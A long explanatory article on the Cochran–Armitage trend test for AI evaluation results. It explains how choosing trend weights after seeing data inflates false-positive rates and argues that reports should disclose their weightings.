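# Choosing Among Several Weightings in a Trend Test: What Happens to the P-value and What AI Evaluation Reports Should Disclose

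## The Cochran–Armitage trend test and its p-value

The Cochran–Armitage trend test checks whether a success rate rises or falls across groups that have a natural order. William Cochran and Peter Armitage published the underlying methods in 1954 and 1955. Toxicologists apply the test to tumour counts at increasing doses, and geneticists apply it to people who carry zero, one or two copies of a gene variant. AI evaluations produce the same kind of data, because a model either solves a task or fails it, and the results often fall into ordered groups, such as the difficulty tiers of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or settings that control how long the model reasons before it answers.

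To run the test, an analyst assigns each group a number, its trend weight. Statisticians usually call these numbers scores, a word that in AI evaluation also means a benchmark result. A weighting is one complete set of trend weights, such as (0, 1, 2) for three groups. Different weightings give different p-values on the same data, and a p-value is valid only if the analyst fixed one weighting before seeing the results.

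### The table and the null hypothesis

Some language models have a setting for reasoning effort. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* describes it as a guide to how much the model should think, with values that can include low, medium and high. To see how the test works, suppose an evaluator draws 120 tasks from a large pool and gives a model each task once, with 30 tasks at low effort, 40 at medium and 50 at high. The model solves 10, 20 and 30 of them, respectively.

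| | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Not solved | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Tasks | 30 | 40 | 50 | 120 |
| Success rate | 33% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

This is a 2×k table, with two possible outcomes and k ordered groups (here k = 3). The null hypothesis is that the true success rate is the same in every group. The observed rates rise from 33% to 60%, but a model with a true rate of 50% at every setting would also show some differences by chance, and occasionally those differences would follow the order of the groups.

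Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (American Statistical Association, 2016), informally define a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the value observed. In a trend test, a p-value of 0.02 means that if the true rates were equal, a trend at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in fifty. It does not mean that there is a 2% chance that the true rates are equal, a misreading that Wasserstein and Lazar warn against.

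By convention, analysts call a result statistically significant when p is at or below 0.05, the 5% level. An analyst who follows this rule with valid p-values will report a trend in about 5% of the cases where none exists (the false-positive rate). There is no mathematical reason to choose 5%. Wasserstein and Lazar recount a complaint by George Cobb, a statistics professor, that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and people use it because colleges taught it to them. They also advise against basing a decision on whether p crosses this threshold. The level is still useful as a fixed standard, because an analyst can check whether a procedure designed to have a 5% false-positive rate achieves that rate.

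### From counts to z

The calculation compares each group with what the null hypothesis predicts for it. Write nᵢ for the number of tasks in group i, xᵢ for the number solved, tᵢ for the group's weight, N for the total number of tasks and r for the overall success rate, here 60/120 = 0.5. If every group shared the overall rate, group i would contain about r·nᵢ successes. The test statistic is

T = Σ tᵢ (xᵢ − r·nᵢ)

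The bracket is the group's surplus or shortfall of successes relative to the null hypothesis, which predicts 15 successes at low effort, 20 at medium and 25 at high. The observed counts are 10, 20 and 30, so low effort has a shortfall of 5, medium effort matches the prediction, and high effort has a surplus of 5. When the weights increase from group to group, surpluses in later groups count for more, so T is positive if the success rate rises and negative if it falls.

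Whether a given T is large depends on how much T would vary by luck alone. Its variance under the null hypothesis is approximately

Var(T) = r(1 − r) Σ nᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ = Σ nᵢtᵢ / N is the average weight over all tasks. The factor r(1 − r) is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, which is greatest at a success rate of 50%. The sum measures how far apart the weights place the tasks. Dividing T by its standard deviation gives the standardized statistic, z = T / √Var(T). In large samples z follows the standard normal distribution when the null hypothesis holds, so it falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

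For the weights (0, 1, 2) the arithmetic is short:

- T = 0 × (−5) + 1 × 0 + 2 × 5 = 10.
- The average weight is (30 × 0 + 40 × 1 + 50 × 2) / 120 = 1.167.
- The sum in the variance is 30 × 1.167² + 40 × 0.167² + 50 × 0.833² = 76.67, so Var(T) = 0.25 × 76.67 = 19.17.
- The standard deviation is 4.38, and z = 10 / 4.38 = 2.28.

*The FREQ Procedure*, a manual page for the statistics package SAS, gives an equivalent formula and also offers an exact calculation, which is safer when the counts are small. *Robust Methods for Disease–Genotype Association in Genetic Association Studies* (Langaas and Bakke, 2013) uses a form in which the numerator here would be 1,200 instead of 10. The denominator is also 120 times larger, so z does not change.

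The last step converts z into a p-value. The two-sided p-value is the probability, if there is no trend, of a z above 2.28 or below −2.28, which is 0.022. The one-sided p-value for a rising trend includes only values above 2.28, so it is half as large, 0.011. Zheng, Freidlin and Gastwirth (2006), in *Comparison of robust tests for genetic association using case-control studies*, use the one-sided test when they know which gene variant raises the risk and the two-sided test otherwise. The same rule suits AI evaluation, where more reasoning does not always help, so the two-sided test is appropriate unless the direction of the effect is known beforehand.

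SAS reports the one-sided p-value for the direction of the observed trend. An analyst who did not choose a direction in advance and quotes that figure is reporting half the two-sided p-value, so a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of 10%.

### Three weightings of the same results

The table below applies the same calculation to the running example with three weightings.

| Weights (low, medium, high) | T | Standard deviation | z | Two-sided p |
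|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | 10 | 4.38 | 2.28 | 0.022 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 5 | 2.37 | 2.11 | 0.035 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 2.70 | 1.85 | 0.064 |

Each weighting is most sensitive to one pattern. The weights (0, 1, 2) suit a steady climb, with a similar gain at each step. The weights (0, 1, 1) combine medium and high effort (50 solved of 90 in the example) and compare them with low effort (10 of 30), so they suit a jump at the first step followed by a plateau. The weights (0, 0, 1) combine low and medium effort (30 of 70) and compare them with high effort (30 of 50), so they suit improvement only at the last step. The invented rates rise by 17 percentage points and then by 10, which is closest to a steady climb, so (0, 1, 2) gives the largest z.

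Geneticists use these three weightings. A variant may raise disease risk by the same amount with each copy, only with the first copy, or only with the second. Zheng and colleagues report which weighting gives the test the most power, the probability of detecting a trend that exists, in each case.

The loss from a poor match can be large. Hothorn and Schaarschmidt (2020), in *A modified Armitage test for more than a linear trend on proportions*, point out that the test is really a test of the slope of a straight line and has comparatively low power against a plateau. One of their data sets comes from a trial of an antifungal cream. The treatment cured 12 of 33 patients at a concentration of 0%, 22 of 28 at 1%, 22 of 32 at 2% and 20 of 31 at 4%. With the concentrations themselves as weights, (0, 1, 2, 4), the formula above gives z = 1.68 and p = 0.09. With (0, 1, 1, 1), which compares any active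 dose with none, it gives z = 3.43 and p = 0.0006. (An analyst who chose the second weighting because the cure rates looked like a plateau could not take that p-value at face value.)

A significant positive trend also does not establish a gain at every step. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) provides an example with four ordered levels of reasoning effort, from none to high. Its regression analysis, which is related to the trend test, pooled several GPT and Gemini models and found a clear linear rise in accuracy (z = 4.06, p < 0.001). Yet two of the smaller models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, did worse at low effort than with no reasoning and recovered only at medium and high effort.

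Only the relative spacing of the weights affects z. Adding a constant to every weight does not change T, because the surpluses and shortfalls always add up to zero (−5 + 0 + 5 in the example). It does not change the variance either, because the variance depends on the weights only through their distances from the average weight. Multiplying every weight by a positive number multiplies T and its standard deviation by that number, so their ratio, z, stays the same. The weights (1, 2, 3) and (0, 10, 20) therefore give the same z as (0, 1, 2). Multiplying by a negative number flips the sign of z but does not change the two-sided p-value.

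With three groups, this leaves only the middle group's weight to choose, because an analyst can always set the first weight to 0 and the last to 1, provided the two differ. Langaas and Bakke write the weights as (0, s, 1). The three weightings in the table correspond to s = 1/2, s = 1 and s = 0.

### Armitage's tonsil data and his advice on weights

Armitage (1955), in *Tests for Linear Trends in Proportions and Frequencies*, used data on 1,398 children to illustrate the gain from taking the order of the groups into account. Doctors had sorted the children by tonsil size and recorded which carried the bacterium *Streptococcus pyogenes*. The carriers were 19 of the 516 children with normal tonsils (3.7%), 29 of the 589 with enlarged tonsils (4.9%) and 24 of the 293 with greatly enlarged tonsils (8.2%).

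The general chi-squared test, which ignores the order of the groups and tests for any difference among them, gives 7.88 on these data. It has 2 degrees of freedom, because three rates can differ in two independent ways, and its p-value is about 0.02. The trend test with equally spaced weights gives z² = 7.19 on 1 degree of freedom, with p = 0.007. The trend statistic is slightly smaller because the general statistic is an upper limit on z² for every possible weighting. The trend test's p-value is also smaller, because a statistic with 1 degree of freedom is less likely to be large by chance than one with 2. In the running example, the general test gives 5.33 (p = 0.07) and the trend test with weights (0, 1, 2) gives 5.22 (p = 0.022), so only the trend test is significant at the 5% level.

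The trend test can miss differences that don't follow a trend. If carriers had been common among children with moderately enlarged tonsils and rare in the other two groups, it could have missed a difference that the general test would have detected.

Fang, Wang and Sha (2009) report in *Armitage's trend test for genome-wide association analysis* Armitage's view that the test is valid whatever weights the analyst chooses, and that the choice affects only its power. It therefore makes sense to choose weights that match the expected trend. When group labels are words, SAS defaults to the row numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, which are equally spaced. Equal spacing is a reasonable default for low, medium and high effort, but it is still an assumption, because the labels give the order of the settings and not the distances between them. An evaluator could just as well argue for weights based on the average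 amount of text the model generates at each setting.

### What is random in a benchmark

In a medical study, the randomness comes mostly from which patients happen to take part. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of randomness in a benchmark result. Prediction noise arises because a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Data noise arises because the benchmark contains one sample of questions, and another equally good sample would have given a somewhat different result. The total variance is the sum of the two variances.

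The factor r(1 − r) in the variance of T is the total variance, data noise plus prediction noise, of a single attempt at a randomly drawn task. For a model that succeeds half the time, this total is 0.25 however the successes are spread across tasks. The variance is all data noise if the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, and all prediction noise if it has an even chance on each task. The formula therefore fits an evaluation in which the model makes one attempt at each of a set of tasks from a wider pool. This pool is usually hypothetical. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions of a benchmark as random draws from an infinite, unseen population.

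Whether the pool matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. If the model in the running example answered identically on every run, its benchmark accuracies would be exactly 33%, 50% and 60%, with no uncertainty to test. The p-value of 0.022 would still be relevant to generalized accuracy, because a different draw of tasks could have produced different rates.

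When answers do vary between runs, the same p-value is conservative for claims about benchmark accuracy, because the formula includes data noise that is irrelevant when the questions are fixed. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes the equivalent effect for confidence intervals. The usual interval around a simple average is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's questions even when the evidence for a difference on similar questions is inconclusive.

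### The independence assumption

The variance formula also assumes that the observations are independent. Within a group, knowing that the model solved one task should not change the probability that it solved another.

Counting repeated runs as new tasks is the clearest violation of independence. Suppose the evaluator runs each of the 120 tasks five times and the model answers identically every time. The counts in the table and T all grow fivefold, but the standard deviation of T grows only by the square root of five. As a result, z rises from 2.28 to 5.11 and the p-value falls below one in a million, even though the evaluator has learned nothing new about the wider pool of tasks. Real models vary between runs, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), models attempted each of fifteen tasks five times per condition,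 and intervals computed over attempts were typically about 1.5 times narrower than intervals computed with the task as the unit.

Related questions cause a similar problem. A benchmark may contain several questions about one reading passage, or translations of one problem into several languages, and a model that fails one of them is likely to fail the others. In simulations reported in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), the correct standard error of a model's average result was about 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive one, depending on the size of the clusters and how strongly results within them were correlated. Miller found ratios of more than three on real evaluations. These ratios are for averages, and the ratio for a trend depends on how the related questions are spread across the groups. As a rough guide, if the correct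 standard deviation of T in the running example were 1.4 times the naive one, the corrected z would be 1.63 and p about 0.10.

Such clusters seem to be common. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) measures how closely questions group by meaning and reports signs of clustering in every benchmark it covers. Questions with similar meanings don't necessarily produce similar results, so this is better evidence that the risk is widespread than that it is large.

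Using the same tasks in every group usually pushes the error the other way. The running example has three separate sets of tasks, but many evaluators would run one set of 40 at low, medium and high effort. A hard task tends to be hard at every setting, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out when the evaluator compares settings. The formula for T does not account for this and overstates the noise, which makes the p-value too large and the test more likely to miss real trends. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the standard error of the difference between two models is about 6 percentage points if the analyst ignores the shared questions and 4 points if the analyst pairs the results by question.

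Analysts who reuse tasks across settings therefore need a test that compares the settings within each task. In an experiment in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), models answered the same five letter-counting questions with no reasoning and with high reasoning, and pooled accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%. Because the questions differed greatly in difficulty, the analysis used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the two settings separately for each question and then combines the comparisons. The regression in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* does something similar by giving each scored item its own baseline. Comparisons across difficulty tiers avoid this problem because each task belongs to only one tier, but related tasks within a tier can still make the p-value too small.

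## Why only one set of weights, fixed in advance, is allowed

Armitage's view that the trend test is valid whatever weights the analyst chooses is correct for any one weighting fixed in advance. If the true success rates are equal, the test gives a significant trend about 5% of the time with the weights (0, 1, 2), with (0, 0, 1), or even with weights chosen at random. The 5% rate does not hold if the analyst uses the largest of several z-values or picks the weights because they suit the results.

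To get a valid p-value, an analyst therefore has to fix the weights before examining the results and use only one set. If the analyst plots the success rates, picks a weighting that matches the plot and runs one test, the p-value is not valid because the results influenced the choice of weights. It is also not valid if the analyst writes down three weightings before the evaluation, runs all three tests and reports the smallest p-value. In both cases the reported p-value is nominal, meaning it was computed as if the reported weighting had been the only possibility.

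### One evaluation, three possible outcomes

Suppose the model in the running example, with 30, 40 and 50 tasks at low, medium and high reasoning effort, has a true success rate of 50% at every setting. Chance could still produce many different sets of counts. The table gives two-sided p-values for three of them, starting with the counts from the previous section. The model solves 60 tasks in total in each case, so the standard deviations calculated earlier still apply.

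| Solved (low, medium, high) | Success rates | p with (0, 1, 2) | p with (0, 1, 1) | p with (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 33%, 50%, 60% | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.064 |
| 9, 24, 27 | 30%, 60%, 54% | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.46 |
| 13, 16, 31 | 43%, 40%, 62% | 0.068 | 0.40 | 0.026 |

An evaluator who commits to (0, 1, 2) in advance would report a significant trend only in the top row. One who commits to (0, 1, 1) would report one in the top two rows, and one who commits to (0, 0, 1) only in the bottom row. An evaluator who chooses the weights after seeing the results can report a significant trend in every row, and each choice would look sensible. Rates of 30%, 60% and 54% look like an early jump, which suits (0, 1, 1), and rates of 43%, 40% and 62% look like a late one, which suits (0, 0, 1).

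When an evaluator fixes one weighting in advance, the outcomes that count as significant have a combined probability of about 5% if there is no trend. An evaluator who picks whichever weighting gives a significant result counts all of those outcomes and some others, so the combined probability must be higher. The increase depends on the number of weightings and how similar they are.

### The argument behind the rule

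The table illustrates an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, that the procedure the analyst used would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed.
2. If the results guide the choice of weights, that choice is part of the procedure.
3. The probability calculated for a single weighting therefore describes a procedure that the analyst did not follow.

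The American Statistical Association's statement defines a p-value in terms of a summary of the data and doesn't mention a procedure. But to know how often a summary would be extreme, we have to know how the analyst would have computed it from other data.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, set this out in notation that carries over directly to trend tests. They write y for the data, T for the test statistic and φ for the choices that go into an analysis, such as which cases to exclude or which comparison to make. In a trend test, y is the table of counts and φ is the weighting. They distinguish four procedures:

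- T(y): only one test is possible.
- T(y; φ): several tests are possible, and the analyst picks one before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the analyst runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the analyst runs several tests and reports the best result.

Suppose one evaluator fixes the weights (0, 1, 2) in advance and another chooses them after looking at a plot. Given the counts 10, 20 and 30, both get z = 2.28 and p = 0.022. If the counts had been 13, 16 and 31, the first would still have used (0, 1, 2) and found p = 0.068, while the second would probably have switched to (0, 0, 1) and found p = 0.026. A p-value depends on the results an evaluator would have gotten from all the counts that chance could produce, so 0.022 is right for the first evaluator but too small for the second.

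Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on a p-value has already accepted that an analysis can be criticised for what the analyst would have done with results that never occurred. They acknowledge that this may seem unfair and call it a somewhat paradoxical feature of frequentist statistics, which judges a method by how it would perform over many repetitions.

### Running only one test

Gelman and Loken think the researchers they criticise are mostly following T(y; φ(y)), but hear the criticism as an accusation of T(y; φ_best(y)), or "fishing" for significance. An analyst who ran only one test will naturally reject that accusation, and may be honest in doing so.

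One of their examples is a psychology paper by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. A study of fertility and voting by Durante and colleagues, published in the same journal and the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy said that they had chosen their days beforehand, following standard practice in their field. But if the days that Durante and colleagues left out had not fitted their theory, Beall and Tracy could have used Durante's definition and called that standard practice too. They also combined red with pink, although a difference in either colour alone would have supported the same theory. Combining the colours is the same kind of decision as combining medium with high effort by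 using the weights (0, 1, 1).

A theory rarely settles such details. *The Statistical Crisis in Science*, the *American Scientist* version of Gelman and Loken's essay, notes that a single research hypothesis corresponds to many possible values of φ. "More reasoning helps" is such a hypothesis, because a steady climb, an early jump and a late jump would all confirm it.

An evaluator could reply that they would have used the same weights whatever the results. Gelman and Loken find this reply implausible in the cases they discuss. They ask why researchers with a complete plan would not register it, and they point out that studies of closely related questions, like the two above, make different choices. I think the reply is more plausible for a trend test than for a psychology experiment, since equal spacing is a common default, but a reader can't check it without a record.

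Evidence from other fields suggests that competent analysts often make different choices with the same data. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a 2018 study in which 29 teams used one data set to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players of color. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for those players) to 2.93 (much higher odds).

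AI agents can now produce hundreds of complete analyses of one data set, and Balaji and colleagues report that the results vary about as much as those of human teams. Asking an agent to "test for a trend" therefore doesn't fix the weights unless the request states them. Balaji and colleagues use the term "silent decision" for a choice that appears in an analysis's code but not in its written report, and a weighting can easily become one. Their software lets a reviewer examine the choices in a collection of analyses without seeing how any one option would change the result. Trend weights are also best chosen without that information.

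An evaluator may also reply that it was right to let the analysis depend on the data, because a report should describe what the evaluation found. Gelman and Loken sympathise, but point out that the p-value then loses its meaning. An evaluator who sees rates of 43%, 40% and 62% can report a gain at the last step as an observation to test on new tasks, but the p-value of 0.026 does not measure the strength of the evidence for it.

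If there is a trend, the weighting with the smallest p-value may well be the closest to the true pattern, but one weighting will give the smallest p-value even when there is no trend.

The problem is most serious when effects are small and data are noisy. Gelman and Loken say multiplicity would matter little if differences and samples were large and measurements were precise. A nominal p-value of one in a million would still be convincing after a choice among three weightings, but 0.022 might not be.

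### Hard cases

Most doubtful cases can be settled by asking whether different outcomes would have led to different weights in the reported test. Following a definite rule is not enough if the rule depends on the results. Rubin's summary *the garden of forking paths* (2017) gives the example of a researcher who drops a questionnaire item if it lowers the questionnaire's internal consistency in the current sample. The researcher would keep the item in some samples and drop it in others, so the analysis can still vary with the data. A rule to use the weights that best match the success rates has the same problem.

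Poorly chosen weights still give a valid test if they are fixed in advance, though the test often has low power. In the antifungal cream trial, an analyst who had committed to the concentrations as weights would have to report p = 0.09, even though (0, 1, 1, 1) gives a far smaller p-value.

**Several planned weightings.** Reporting the smallest of three p-values breaks the rule even if the analyst listed all three weightings beforehand, because the counts still determine which weighting is reported. Counts of 10, 20 and 30 would lead to a report based on (0, 1, 2), and counts of 9, 24 and 27 to one based on (0, 1, 1). The list is still useful, because the analyst can use it to calculate how often the smallest of the three p-values would be this low by chance, and report that as an adjusted p-value. An analyst who chose a weighting from a plot has no definite list to adjust for.

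Running several tests does not raise the false-positive rate if the analyst named one of them as the main test beforehand. It also does not raise the rate if the analyst claims a trend only when every weighting is significant, because that is harder than reaching significance with any particular one. None of the three outcomes in the table would meet this standard.

*A Review of Tests for Detecting a Monotone Dose-Response Relationship* (Chuang-Stein and Agresti, 1997) recommends that an analyst who is unsure about the weights try two or three sensible sets and see whether the conclusions agree. Its example is a trial in which 802 trauma patients received a placebo or one of three doses of a drug. The five outcomes, ordered from death to good recovery, need weights as well as the doses. With equally spaced weights for the doses, z was 3.10 for equally spaced outcome weights, 3.59 for the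 outcome weights (0, 1, 6, 9, 10) and 2.35 for (0, 0, 1, 3, 10). All three results are significant, so the conclusion does not depend on which of these sets is used, but reporting only the 3.59 would have hidden how much the strength of the evidence varies.

Some analysts use midranks, which are weights based on group sizes that statistical software can calculate automatically. The analyst lines up all the tasks by group and gives each group the average position of its tasks. In the running example, the midranks are 15.5, 50.5 and 95.5, equivalent to (0, 0.44, 1), and the p-value is 0.024. Midranks depend on how many tasks each group contains and not on which tasks the model solved, so they meet both conditions as long as the evaluator set the group sizes without reference to the results.

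Midranks can still be poor weights. Chuang-Stein and Agresti warn that groups with few observations receive similar midranks even when they are far apart in practice. In a benchmark with 200 easy tasks, 10 medium and 10 hard, the midranks are equivalent to weights of (0, 0.91, 1), which treat medium and hard tasks as almost the same. Chuang-Stein and Agresti generally prefer weights that reflect the analyst's judgement of the distances between groups. Graubard and Korn had already studied the effect of such choices for tables of this kind in 1987.

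**Weights measured during the evaluation.** An evaluator might base the weights on the average length of the model's output at each effort setting. If those averages come from the same runs as the success rates, the two may not be independent. For example, if the model writes more when it is failing, extra failures that occur by chance in one group would also raise that group's weight. The effect is small if the averages are far apart, and the evaluator can avoid it by measuring output length on a separate set of tasks.

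**Weights learned from an earlier model.** If an earlier model improved between low and medium effort and then levelled off, (0, 1, 1) is a reasonable choice for its successor because it doesn't depend on the new model's results. However, the evaluator should use new tasks. Suppose the high-effort group happened to contain easier tasks in the earlier evaluation. If the same tasks return in the same groups, the new model will probably do better on them too, and the weights will fit its results for the same accidental reason. This is a bigger problem for claims about the wider pool of tasks than for claims about the benchmark's fixed questions.

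### Choosing weights to find no trend

An evaluator may also prefer a result that is not significant. Suppose the 120 tasks measure a dangerous capability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, and the developer wants to report that extra reasoning does not increase it. With the counts 10, 20 and 30, the weights (0, 0, 1) give p = 0.064, so the developer could report "no significant trend".

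In *Min and Max Scorings for Two-Sample Ordinal Data*, Kimeldorf, Sampson and Whitaker (1992) propose checking how much the choice of weights could affect the result by calculating the smallest and largest test statistics over all monotone weights, meaning weights that never decrease from the first group to the last. If both statistics are significant, or neither is, the choice of monotone weights doesn't change the conclusion. If only one is, the analyst has to justify the weights on scientific grounds. They explicitly reject using the method to find weights that make a result significant or insignificant.

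When the success rates rise from group to group, the strongest monotone weighting has the same spacing as the rates. In the running example, the rate rises by 16.7 percentage points and then by 10, so the strongest weights are (0, 0.625, 1), with z = 2.31 and p = 0.021. The weakest monotone weighting for rising rates always divides the groups into two blocks, so only (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) need checking. The smallest z is 1.85, from (0, 0, 1), which is the weighting the developer would have picked.

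With the weights written as (0, s, 1), the trend is significant at the 5% level for every s from about 0.10 to 1, so only the bottom tenth of the range supports the developer's statement. Kimeldorf and colleagues suggest that comparisons of this kind might help with mixed results, but do not develop the idea. The proportion of the range is not a probability, because some values of s are more plausible than others.

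Choosing the weighting that gives the weakest evidence of a trend lowers the false-positive rate, since the developer reports a trend only when even that weighting shows one. It also raises the chance of missing a real trend, which the 5% significance level does not limit. Even with weights fixed in advance, p = 0.064 would be poor evidence that no trend exists. The success rate was 43% at low and medium effort combined and 60% at high effort, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1 to 35 percentage points.

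### The case against adjustment

A long-standing argument in epidemiology against adjusting p-values for the number of comparisons also rests on the risk of missing real effects. A link between one chemical and one disease is no weaker because the researcher also examined ten other chemicals. Adjusting makes each real link harder to detect and seems to penalise researchers for being thorough.

This argument is strongest when the comparisons address separate questions and the researcher reports all of them. Three weightings of the same counts address nearly the same question, and the problem arises when the evaluator reports only the most favourable answer. If a report gives all three p-values, each is correct for its own weighting, and readers can see that they range from 0.022 to 0.064. The argument therefore supports reporting all three p-values, but not presenting 0.022 as if it were the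 only result.

When missing a trend would be harmful, as with a dangerous capability, an evaluator can decide beforehand to use a significance level of 10% instead of 5%. This allows more false alarms, but it does so openly and at a known rate.

### Likelihoods and Bayesian models

A more fundamental objection is to the first premise. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence that data provide about an unknown quantity depends only on how probable the observed data are under each possible value of that quantity. Results that did not occur are therefore irrelevant, and so is what the evaluator would have done with them.

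Anyone who accepts this principle has reason to abandon p-values altogether, but the principle gives no reason to keep them and drop only the rule about weights. It also doesn't remove the problem of choosing a pattern after seeing the results. The counts 10, 20 and 30 are about 15 times more probable if the true rates are 33%, 50% and 60% than if they are all 50%. But those rates come from the results, and rates chosen this way always fit at least as well as equal rates, even when there is no trend.

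A Bayesian analysis deals with this by assigning probabilities to the possible patterns before the results are known. Suppose the evaluator considers three patterns in which the success rate rises from 40% at low effort to 60% at high effort. The rate at medium effort is 50% in a steady climb, 60% in an early jump and 40% in a late jump, which correspond to the weights (0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The counts 10, 20 and 30 are 11.3 times more probable under the steady climb than under a constant rate of 50%, and 5.0 times more probable under either jump.

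If the three patterns were equally likely beforehand, the evidence for a trend is the average of these ratios, 7.1. This average is a Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds of a trend against no trend. It already accounts for the patterns that fit less well, so it needs no further adjustment. An evaluator who reports 11.3 after seeing the results has in effect given the two jumps a prior probability of zero because they did not fit.

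The prior also has to be reasonable. Gelman and Loken discuss Bem's experiment on extrasensory perception, in which participants guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, against 50% expected by chance (p = 0.01). A flat prior, which treats every possible success rate as equally likely, gives a probability of over 99% that the true rate exceeds 50%. Gelman and Loken consider that prior inappropriate because earlier research had not established any conditions in which people could reliably achieve such a rate.

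Some evaluators already use Bayesian methods. *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses hierarchical models, which estimate the results for all groups jointly. These models typically pull extreme estimates from small groups towards the overall average, so chance differences are less likely to stand out. AISI says the framework can compare many language models or benchmarks without statistical adjustments. One demonstration estimates how reasoning effort and task difficulty affect the success of four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents.

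This approach reduces the problem of comparing many groups, but it does not choose the trend weights. A hierarchical model can treat low, medium and high effort as unordered categories, which requires no weights but ignores the order of the settings. If it estimates a slope instead, the analyst must assign a number to each setting. Trying several sets of numbers and keeping the one with the steepest slope would exaggerate the trend, and pulling the group estimates together would not correct for that search.

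The analyst could instead treat the middle weight s as unknown, give it a prior such as a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and average the results over its possible values. The analyst would then not need to commit to one weighting, but would still have to choose the prior without consulting the results.

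## How much the false-positive rate rises

An evaluator who reports the best of the three weightings in the running example has a false-positive rate of about 10% instead of 5%. Allowing all other monotone weights raises the rate only slightly more when there are three groups, but the rate rises with the number of groups and reaches about 26% with ten. If the evaluator would accept any weights, including weights that rise and then fall, the rate is about 15% with three groups and 92% with ten.

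These figures apply when the null hypothesis is true and the evaluator uses the usual cut-off for one fixed weighting. They also rely on the normal approximation, which requires reasonably large groups.

### Why different weightings give related z-values

If three tests at the 5% level were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 14.3% of the time (1 − 0.95³). If they always agreed, the figure would be 5%. The rate for three weightings of one table falls between these two figures because the tests use the same counts but weight them differently. For instance, a lucky run at high effort increases the surplus in the group with the largest weight, which raises all three z-values.

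The correlation ρ measures how closely two z-values move together. For one weighting with weights tᵢ and another with weights uᵢ, it is

ρ = Σ nᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)(uᵢ − ū) / √[ Σ nᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)² × Σ nᵢ (uᵢ − ū)² ]

The correlation ρ between the two T statistics equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets of weights, with each group counted once for every task in it. This follows from the variance formula for T. The covariance of the two statistics is r(1 − r) Σ nᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)(uᵢ − ū), and r(1 − r) cancels when we divide by the two standard deviations. The evaluator can therefore calculate ρ before running the model, because it depends only on the weights and the group sizes.

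In the running example, the correlation between (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 1) is ρ = 41.67 / √(76.67 × 29.17) = 0.88. The correlation is 0.84 between (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1), but only 0.49 between (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1).

For that last pair, Zheng, Joo and colleagues (2007), in *Robust ranks of true associations in genome-wide case-control association studies*, give a shorter formula:

ρ = √[ n₁n₃ / ((n₁ + n₂)(n₂ + n₃)) ]

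With groups of 30, 40 and 50 tasks, the correlation between the two weightings is √(1,500 / 6,300) = 0.49. The weightings differ only in where they place the middle group, so they are nearly identical when that group is very small and almost uncorrelated when it contains most of the tasks.

Two weightings can give very different results when the correlation is well below 1. The same paper ranks 9,187 genetic variants in a simulated data set by the strength of their trend. One variant ranked 6th with the weights (0, 1, 2) or (0, 1, 1), but 8,172nd with (0, 0, 1).

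### The best of three weightings

In their 2006 comparison of tests, Zheng and colleagues warn that running two tests and choosing the significant one raises the false-positive rate. Their framework also lets us calculate the increase. In large samples, the z-values follow a joint normal distribution with the correlations above, so the false-positive rate is the probability that at least one z-value falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96.

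In the running example, an evaluator who uses only (0, 1, 2) has a false-positive rate of 5%. Adding (0, 0, 1) as a second option raises it to 7.2%, and adding (0, 1, 1) as a third raises it to 9.7%.

Most of the increase comes from the two least similar weightings, (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). An evaluator who chose between only those two would have a false-positive rate of 9.1%. The weights (0, 1, 2) are the sum of the other two sets, so their T is the sum of the other two T values (10 = 5 + 5 in the running example). Any two results therefore determine the third, but the third can still cross the cut-off when neither of the others does.

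The rate varies moderately with the group sizes. With three equal groups, it is again 9.7%. It approaches its maximum, about 11.5%, when nearly all the tasks are in the middle group and the two outer groups are equal. It falls towards 5% when the middle group is almost empty.

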